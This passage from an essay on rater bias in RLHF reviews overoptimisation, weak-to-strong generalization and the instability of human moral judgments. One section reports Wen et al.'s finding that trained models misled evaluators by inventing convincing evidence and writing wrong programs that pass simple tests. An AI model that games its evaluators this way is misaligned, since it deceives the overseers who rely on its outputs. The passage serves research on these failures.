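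The team also simulated an agent that crosses a small grid with a goal and some cliffs, and that makes some proportion of its moves at random. When none of its moves were random, simulated raters who assumed this produced an average result of 7.9, against 3.5 for raters who thought that half were random. When half of its moves really were random, the accurate belief did better, at −7.4 against −8.5. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four conditions. The exception was when the agent made 10% of its moves at random, where raters did better by assuming that it was perfect.

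Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's ratings depend on such beliefs. They showed one group a video of a car driving well, another a video of it drifting and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips, one faster and one more cautious. After filtering for attention, the team analysed 46 people in each group and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The study gives modest evidence, from driving clips, that beliefs about a system affect how people rate it.

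These beliefs make it harder to say what a correct rating is. Suppose the defect in the car is a scratched door that the friend could see if he looked. A rater might reasonably approve a reply that tells the seller he needn't mention it, because she trusts the chatbot to answer differently about brakes. If the chatbot instead learns that sellers may keep quiet about defects in general, her rating was right about this reply but still taught the wrong lesson. Ten raters who trusted the chatbot in the same way would all make this mistake.

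### What it would take to tell bias from preference

Several results from 2025 and 2026 show more exactly what ratings can determine and what has to come from elsewhere. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) takes its conditions from causal inference, the study of when data show what causes what. One condition is that nothing hidden affects both which replies a rater compares and which one she prefers. Expertise can break this condition. If mechanics tend to receive more technical replies than other users, and also judge them differently, the data will mix the effect of the reply with the effect of the rater. Developers can correct for this by recording expertise and adjusting for it, but not if they know nothing about their raters.

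*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that give each reply an average score and a spread, because some replies divide opinion. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice the same. The paper proposes adding judgments of single replies against two fixed standards, such as whether a reply is acceptable or excellent. Two different standards are enough to fix the scale, but they don't show whether the raters' standards are right.

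Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, come closest to the problem of shared error. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. If the user mistakes 40% of failures for successes, whatever he already believes, then options that succeed 50% and 70% of the time will seem to him to succeed 70% and 82% of the time. He will behave exactly like an unbiased user in a world where those are the true rates. They prove that the observer can do no better than guess which of the two users he is watching, however long he watches.

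Confirmation bias is different because the user's mistakes depend on what he already believes. He may keep choosing an inferior option forever because he reads its failures as successes. Whether choices alone could reveal the bias is an open question, but Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer can detect it by intervening. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias stays with it. If the user was confident enough in the option beforehand, the observer can make the chance of misjudging him arbitrarily small by making the run of failures long enough.

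The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. A user who sees every failure correctly but overlooks some successes will respond to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. The test also works only because the observer controls the outcomes and knows that they are failures. A developer can do something similar by giving raters questions whose answers he already knows. To do this with the seller's question, he would first need to know whether the seller may keep quiet.

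## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To measure how often raters make mistakes and how training handles those mistakes, researchers have chosen tasks with a standard separate from the ratings, such as tests that a program must pass. They can then track both the ratings and the results on the standard during training.

### How training can spoil a reliable sign

Suppose that, before training, a chatbot's longer replies are usually better because they contain more information. A reward model fitted to raters' choices will then learn to give long replies high scores, and training on those scores will make the chatbot write longer replies. But a chatbot can lengthen a reply without adding information, so length becomes a less reliable sign of quality, even though the raters' tastes have not changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward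 Model Overoptimization* because some of their trained models wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

People often sum this up as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A milder effect appears even if the sign keeps its connection with quality.

Suppose that the quality of a chatbot's replies follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one unit. Each rating is the reply's true quality plus an error. The errors are independent of quality, average zero and have the same standard deviation as quality, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. A developer draws 100 replies to one question and keeps the one with the highest rating. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above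 the mean, so the winner's rating is about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 units above average. Its quality is only about 1.8 units above average, because half of the variance in ratings comes from error.

In general, quality's share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, that share would be a fifth, and the winner would be about 5.6 units above average in rating and about 1.1 in quality.

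The 100 ratings were right on average, but the winner's is 1.8 units too high because picking the top rating favours replies whose errors raised their ratings. The developer still got a better reply than a random choice would have given him. If he chose from 10,000 replies, the winner's rating would be about 5.4 units above average and its quality about 2.7 above. On these assumptions, choosing from more replies always improves quality on average, though by less than the ratings suggest. Overoptimisation, where the replies get worse as the score rises, must therefore come from something the example leaves out.

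### Rare errors of enormous size

A few errors may be huge. Suppose that ratings are exact, except that one reply in a thousand contains a flourish that raises its rating by a random amount between 100 and 1,000 units without improving its quality. Among 100 replies there is usually no flourish, and the highest-rated reply is on average about 2.3 units better than a random one, compared with 2.5 if all ratings were exact. Among 10,000 replies there are about ten flourishes, and the reply whose flourish adds the most nearly always gets the highest rating. Its quality is about average, so searching more replies has removed the whole gain.

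Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model helps with this problem when errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its extremes become rare very fast.

Developers measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained system gives reply x with probability P(x), and the starting model gave it with probability Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all replies of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero if nothing has changed, and choosing the best of 100 replies produces a divergence of about 3.6. If the system learns to use the flourish in one reply in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the average rating rises by about 5 units. But the divergence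 is only 0.014, so a penalty on drift would barely increase.

Kwa and colleagues proved a general version. If the error is heavy-tailed, some systems have an average score as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like, but are no better in quality than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty improves quality without limit. The heavy-tailed result proves only that such systems exist, and the team thought training was more likely to increase both the score and the divergence than to find one of them.

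They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and, with the larger model, 16,000 chatbot replies, then searched for text with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. The search found nothing of much use for raising scores, since a system that gave the best text it found 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in score for a divergence of 13.

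This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. The good result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they aren't in practice. In the car sale, the raters' liking for warmth would break that assumption if warm replies were more likely to permit something wrong.

### A reward model in place of the truth

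Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on overoptimisation in reward models. Paying people to judge replies throughout training would have cost too much, so they replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built by Ouyang and colleagues. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on nine tenths of these comparisons and held back the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n replies and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. They tracked the gold score throughout but never used it in the optimisation.

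The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For the best-of-n method, the curve followed a simple formula. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it reads:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β describes how strongly it then declines. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For instance, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 replies. It would be zero at d = 4, the best of about 24 million replies. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted was d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

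The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the gold score well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data would be.

Larger proxies and proxies fitted to more comparisons reached higher gold scores and declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same comparisons four times did not help.

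Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and improved less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Penalising divergence worked much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, though the team warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

The worked example with normal errors cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because in that example quality always rises with the rating. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the proxy's data. For example, longer answers may have been better in the comparisons used to train the proxy, which then gave high scores to answers so long that the pattern no longer held. Fresh comparisons of the new replies should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculated that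 spreading the same optimisation over k rounds, with new ratings in each, raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to ln k. New ratings would not remove the milder loss from picking replies that the proxy overrates by chance.

By design, the gold model in this experiment both supplied the ratings and defined the right answer, so its ratings could not be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore measured only how far a proxy departs from the judge it learned from. They point out that a second kind of overoptimisation arises when the judge's choices depart from what people really want.

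### How much training a set of ratings can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale to measure how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew 600 replies to each of 1,000 requests and fitted proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach before overoptimisation set in, using 128 new requests with 8,192 replies each.

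They started from a theoretical limit. Suppose that the quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed divergence and p the proportion of replies that are relevant to a given request, then:

gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The part with M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best he can do is choose the best of the relevant replies among those 2M. The expected best of n normal draws grows only about as fast as the square root of ln n. This is the same slow growth as in the worked example, where going from 100 replies to 10,000 raised the gain in quality from 1.8 to 2.7.

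The experiment fitted this pattern. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, whereas a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which curve fitted better. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M. Returns diminish steeply under either curve. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

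The result also implies that the divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more. Optimising beyond this limit does not improve quality further and may reduce it.

Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of the choices. The pattern held, though less tightly, and they suspect that averaging out such noise takes more comparisons. The noise was independent across comparisons, so the experiment did not test errors that raters share. The team says human preferences still need to be tested.

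Another remedy is to train several reward models and score replies cautiously where they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. They also cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a system directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Training that misleads the people who judge it

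Gao and colleagues studied a fault that a developer could catch by asking the raters again. If the reward model's score rises while the raters like the replies less, the reward model is wrong. That check fails if training the model also makes the raters worse judges.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known answers, using models of 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. The researchers trained each model in the standard way and had people judge its output from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

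Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, did the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with experience of the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and each task used 250 questions.

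The team tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on verdicts that people gave on similar answers with no time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests per program.

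In all three set-ups, approval rose and correctness barely changed. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
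| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. A developer who reversed the evaluators' verdicts after training with that reward model would have been right more often than one who accepted them.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so a drop in effort does not explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is good for reading (p = 0.003 for both reward models) and borderline for programming (p = 0.049). As a further check, the team trained models on correctness itself.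 Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong.

The evaluators' written explanations help show what changed. Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often muddled, and some switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the model's invented evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. Before training, consistency, convincing evidence and passing tests were reasonable signs of a right answer. For example, a program that passes a few tests is more likely to be right than one that fails them, but training produced programs that passed such tests without being right.

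Lang and colleagues had proved that raters who see only part of what happened can reward a system for looking good. They add that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Wen's evaluators were far from this ideal, because they could not know that this system's tidy arguments had become a poor sign of a right answer.

The study covered only two tasks and two small models, and its evaluators worked under time limits. For part of the study the team focused on a different selection of questions, and they later reweighted the results to correct for this. The programming reward substituted for human ratings rather than modelling them. Wen and colleagues think that developers who check a few examples by hand could miss the same fault, because they are human evaluators too. Sometimes the change is obvious enough for users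 to complain, as they did about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### When a model does better than its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model trained on the verdicts of judges who make mistakes can be better than those judges. To study a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, they used small language models to stand in for the people and large ones for the systems.

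In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Burns et al. (2023) fitted a small model to correct answers and used it to label new examples, so some of the labels were wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. They reported the performance gap recovered, which is the larger model's improvement over the small model when trained on the small model's labels, divided by its improvement when trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, the larger model 75%, and the larger model trained on correct answers 90%, the gap recovered is 15/30, or one half.

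Across 22 language tasks, including some on ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker system from 2019. Burns and colleagues improved on this by adding a training term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest model, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

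The gain arises because the larger student model has already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, so the labels mainly indicate which task to do. The teacher's mistakes are also hard to copy exactly when they depend on odd gaps in the smaller model's knowledge. Larger students reproduced their teacher's errors less often.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical result for regression, where a model predicts a number. When a large model is trained to fit a small model's labels, its error is lower than the small model's by at least its misfit, the amount by which it fails to fit those labels. If the small model's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the large model's error is at most 0.20. The gain depends on that training, since a model that contradicted the small model at random would get worse.

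Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student model trained straightforwardly on its teacher's labels should reproduce the teacher perfectly, errors included, and so be no more accurate than the teacher. They saw signs of this within a single pass through the data. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then dropped as the student fitted the teacher's mistakes.

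Errors that are easy to learn are therefore the dangerous ones. If raters prefer warm replies regardless of the advice, a large model will quickly learn this simple pattern. A model trained on the ten raters' verdicts might well correct scattered mistakes, such as a missed word, and still learn their preference for warmth.

Burns and colleagues also tried reward modelling, using the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. The results were much weaker than on language tasks, and the researchers did not know why. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the replies, ignoring the ratings, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

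In the reward modelling task, the human raters' choice counted as correct. A perfect result would have shown that a large model could learn to predict people's ratings from a small model's flawed imitation of them, but not that it could find the right answer where the raters were wrong. The other tasks come closer to testing this, because the small model's labels stood in for fallible human verdicts and the researchers had better answers to compare them with.

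Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison with people is imperfect. A powerful system trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, so it may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. Many of the test tasks probably appeared in GPT-4's training text with good human answers, so a system that needed knowledge no person had written down might not show the same gain. They also did not test whether a reward model trained this way would stay accurate when another system was optimised against it.

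A developer who wants a system to be better than its raters needs a reason to count its disagreements with them as improvements. In these experiments, the researchers could check the disagreements against held-out answers. If the raters define the right answer, the system cannot be better than they are.

### A driving system and a codebook

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used an ethical theory as the standard. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook of rules fixed the right action in each scenario. Under a utilitarian rule, the right action was the one with the fewest casualties. Under a rule the team called Kantian, the car always had to stay on course.

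Two people from a college population, neither trained in ethics, then compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these choices and trained a small driving system on 70% learned reward and 30% fixed safety reward. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing.

On the test scenarios, the system trained with human ratings agreed with the utilitarian rule 42.5% of the time (17 of 40). It never swerved left, although this was the right action in half of the scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored about 50% over the full set. A system trained on the fixed reward alone reached 90.3% accuracy, but this is the peak of a training curve, so it is not strictly comparable with the 42.5%. The Kantian version tested little beyond whether the training software worked, since one action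 was always right.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over reducing casualties, and that the system learned this faithfully. This might be true, but the evidence is weak. Two raters cannot represent people in general, as the team acknowledges, and the team kept no statistics on how well the people who applied the codebook agreed. A preference for self-sacrifice also does not explain why a system would swerve right but never left, which looks at least partly like a failure of training.

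The paper is also inconsistent about its standard, describing the utilitarian rule in some places as minimising total casualties and in others as minimising pedestrian casualties. The two rules can require different choices when the car could save pedestrians by sacrificing its passengers, the kind of case in which the raters supposedly erred.

Even a perfect experiment would have shown only that the ratings departed from utilitarianism. Someone who thinks it is wrong to steer a car into a bystander, even to save two others, could conclude from the same data that the raters were right and the codebook was wrong. When a program fails its tests, we know that the evaluator who approved it made a mistake. The codebook, however, rests on a disputed moral view, so calling the raters biased assumes that this view is correct.

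### What "overoptimised" presupposes

Calling a result overoptimised means claiming that the score went up while something more important went down. This claim makes sense only if there is a standard other than the score. Gao and colleagues used the gold model as that standard, Wen and colleagues used the answers to the questions, and Mbrice and colleagues used the codebook.

A developer who holds that his raters define the right answer can still say that a reward model has been overoptimised if its score rises while the raters like the replies less, but he cannot say that the raters' own approval has been overoptimised. In Wen's programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, so he would have to call the training a success, which is absurd if the program crashes. He would have to reason the same way about the car sale, though the absurdity is less obvious there. If training taught the chatbot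 to defend the seller's silence so smoothly that nine raters out of ten approved instead of seven, he would have to call the advice better.

Defenders of Firth can reasonably reply that the ideal observer supplies the missing standard. He would know that the chatbot invented the quotation and that the program fails on large numbers, and a smooth argument would not persuade him. On this view, overoptimisation means that real raters' approval rises while the replies move away from what an ideal observer would approve. None of these experiments counts against that view. In the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people who judged without a time limit, so better-placed judges set the standard, though the experiment fits the evidential reading just as well.

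The reply creates a problem for developers because it treats raters' votes only as evidence, and Wen's results suggest that training a model on those votes can make them weaker evidence. A vote of seven to three on responses from a model not trained to win votes may therefore be better evidence than a vote of nine to one on responses from a model that was.

The reply is also less secure for theories with a more human judge. Brandt and Campbell would accept a calm, impartial person who knows the relevant facts, but a system trained on the approval of people like her might still be able to persuade her. A theorist could add that the judge must not be under the influence of the system she is judging. If the system deceived her, Sobel's defence of idealising would justify the addition, because what she approved of was not as she pictured it. If the system only presented true facts in the most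 appealing way, it is harder to say why her approval should not count, unless the presentation led her away from an answer that was already right.

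## Studies of how reliable human moral judgments are

Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The car sale has no agreed answer key, so researchers who study moral judgment often use a weaker check, asking the same person about the same case again some days later. If she gives the opposite verdict without having learned anything new about the case, at least one of the verdicts was wrong.

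Asking people to judge the same case twice gives a minimum rate of error. If 14 people in 100 reverse their verdict, at least 14 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, which is 7%. It gives no maximum, because a rater who always prefers the warmer reply would agree with herself every time and could still be wrong about every dishonest request. The check also assumes that raters can be wrong, which they cannot be if their own preferences define the right answer.

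### The same dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. In one, a shark is heading for five swimmers, and a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw it towards a single swimmer instead. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they answered again, with the characters' names changed so that they would be less likely to remember the cases.

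On average, 14% of participants crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was lowest for a dilemma about an organ transplant, at 8% (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%), and highest for one about diverting poisonous gas, at 20% (16% to 26%). The reversals were spread across many participants, with just over half reversing at least one of their six verdicts and most of those reversing only one or two.

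The average reversal was 3.56 points, compared with a minimum of two (between 3 and 5), so many people went from a fairly firm yes to a fairly firm no, or the other way. Some of them may have misread the scale. That would fit the transplant dilemma, where the fewest people reversed but those who did moved 4.55 points on average.

### Who should get the kidney

Raters usually choose between two options, so studies of repeated choices resemble their work more closely. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers chose three of the six to be lopsided and three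 to be close.

In the larger of the two studies, participants picked the patient they usually chose about 99% of the time in the lopsided pairs and 86% to 88% of the time in the close ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six pairs.

Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. The inconsistent answers do not look hasty either, since in the close pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the two patients were in the participant's own judgment, which the researchers estimated by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices.

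Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Their judgments were also more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient.

| Study | People analysed | Repetition | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | Twice, 6–8 days apart | People who reversed their verdict | 14% (8–20% by dilemma) |
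| Boerstler and colleagues, smaller study | 19 | Up to 10 sessions in two weeks | Answers that departed from the person's usual choice | About 1% in lopsided pairs, 5–10% in close ones |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | 52 | Up to 10 sessions in two weeks, twice in each | As above | 1% or less in lopsided pairs, 12–14% in close ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 3–5 sessions within two weeks, twice in each | As above | 6–20%, higher with more trade-offs |

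The two measures are not directly comparable, because a person who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Participants varied a lot, and allowing for that lowers the figure to roughly 20%. Close kidney choices were therefore about as unstable as answers to the gas dilemma.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a single verdict provides. Suppose that a rater's settled view of close moral cases is right 75% of the time, and that her verdicts depart from it 14% of the time. A single verdict is then right 68% of the time (0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14), so it should shift the odds by a factor of about 2.1, compared with 3 for her settled view. Asking her twenty times would reveal her settled view but could not improve on it. Wavering makes her verdicts less reliable, but in this example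 it matters less than whether her settled view is right, which repeat tests cannot measure.

Boerstler and colleagues worry that people changing their answers also makes the group's choice uncertain. In one close pair, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A, and they think the instability makes it hard to be sure that the group really preferred A. The small sample would be a bigger problem than random changes, though. Correcting for those changes would only raise A's share to about 54%, and with just 52 people, a margin that narrow could easily have gone the other way.

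### Noise, indifference or a change of mind

A changed verdict may be an improvement if the person has thought again or talked the case over with a friend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this by inviting their participants back for a third session, and 241 of them gave usable answers.

Most of the reversals did not last, though a change of mind made for a reason should. Someone who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third (odds ratio 4.94, interval 3.59 to 6.85). About 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness barely predicted who would change their verdicts.

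The researchers admit that the test is not conclusive, since people often misreport how they reached a judgment. A stronger design would give participants arguments against their judgments between sessions and record how they respond.

The kidney studies also show some real drift in people's judgments. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), whereas it would not have depended on the gap if people had only been wavering around a fixed view. About half the participants also tended to base their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, the same obstacle that Armstrong and Mindermann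 described.

Judges may also change their answers because they are indifferent. A judge who thinks two patients have equally good claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without making a mistake either time, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent. When an indifferent judge clicks one of two options, the click records a preference the judge doesn't have, so a developer would mistake an arbitrary choice for a moral view.

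### Order and wording

Much of this wavering is probably independent from person to person, since one person's mood and distractions on a given day have little to do with another's. If so, a large panel averages it out. Other influences push everyone's judgments the same way, and researchers usually detect them by showing two groups the same case in different forms.

In the classic example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. People tend to choose the certain programme. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, so that 400 will certainly die under the first, people tend to choose the gamble.

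Comparing groups that saw different wordings doesn't show how many individuals the wording affects. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose the certain programme, the wording might change the answers of 20% of people, all in the same direction, or of 50%, with 35% going one way and 15% the other. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a related objection to earlier work. They argue that such comparisons cannot establish the extent of framing effects, and they tested four kinds on the same people instead. For a developer who takes a majority vote, however, the gap between the groups matters more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

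The form of a question can affect moral judgments as much as its wording. In six studies with 719 people in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that which of two actions people judge more moral can reverse depending on how they are asked. For instance, it can depend on whether they consider the actions side by side or one at a time. Shoppers show the same pattern with products. Raters who compare replies in pairs all answer the same form of question, so they share any bias it produces. A second panel that scored each reply separately might reveal this bias, but the developer would still have to decide which panel to believe.

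### Judges with training

A natural remedy is to hire better judges, such as philosophers who specialise in ethics. They have spent years on cases like these and know that order and wording can mislead people.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which scenario came first. Some pairs came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a man into its path. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two acts alike.

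Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged trolley cases and versions of the disease problem. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

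The order and wording still swayed the philosophers as much as the other academics, and a fifteen-second delay for reflection made no difference. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on these issues, were swayed just as much. The study is a sizeable replication by the original team, but its participants were people who answered an emailed invitation and reported their own expertise. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to reflect, so a week of argument might still reduce these effects.

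The order effect does not seem to be a kind of learning. Even if the pushing case brings out something about the diverting case that people would otherwise miss, both groups have read both cases by the end of the questionnaire, so their final opinions should be similar. In the 2012 experiment the order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, and it is hard to see how the order of two examples could be a reason to accept a principle.

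Other evidence on training is mixed. Reviewing earlier work, Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that philosophers do unusually well on short puzzles designed to tempt people into a wrong answer, but that intelligence analysts were more prone to the disease effect than college students. Training might also change the direction of a bias rather than its size. Tobia et al. studied whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. By Schwitzgebel and Cushman's account, the philosophers' bias was about as large as other people's but ran the opposite way. If that result holds up, a panel of ethicists and a panel of lay raters would each have a shared error, and the two errors would partly cancel in a mixed panel.

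Developers can make order effects cancel out across raters by shuffling the cases for each rater, as they can with the position of the replies. Wording effects are harder to remove because the wording of a chatbot's reply is part of what raters judge. Telling the seller he may "keep quiet about a fault" permits the same act as telling him he may "hide a defect", and which phrase the raters read depends on the chatbot.

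### What Rawls would discard

Rawls excluded judgments about hypothetical cases. Applied strictly, his rule would exclude every verdict in these studies and most ratings, since a rater seldom knows whether a case, such as someone selling a car, is real.

Suppose Rawls relaxed that rule but still required verdicts to be stable across judges and times. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, the three lopsided pairs would pass easily, with over 99% of answers in agreement. Answers on the close pairs split 63 to 37, 53 to 47 and 72 to 28, and individuals also contradicted themselves. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls describes both faults: judges who decide "one way one day, and another the next" and judges who divide among themselves. He would probably discard all the verdicts on the close pairs.

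It is less clear which judgments his requirement that judges feel certain would exclude. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not ask people how confident they were, but the size of the reversals suggests that some firm verdicts would meet the requirement and still change a week later. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results also suggest this, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were as easily swayed as the rest.

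A developer might instead apply the stability rule to raters, keeping only those who judge the same case the same way each time. But Keswani and colleagues found that people who relied on more features of the patients were less stable, so this could leave a panel of people who ignore most of each case. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain would be stable, but she would be applying a rule, and Rawls excluded verdicts that people reach by consciously applying principles.

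### Hard cases and ordinary ones

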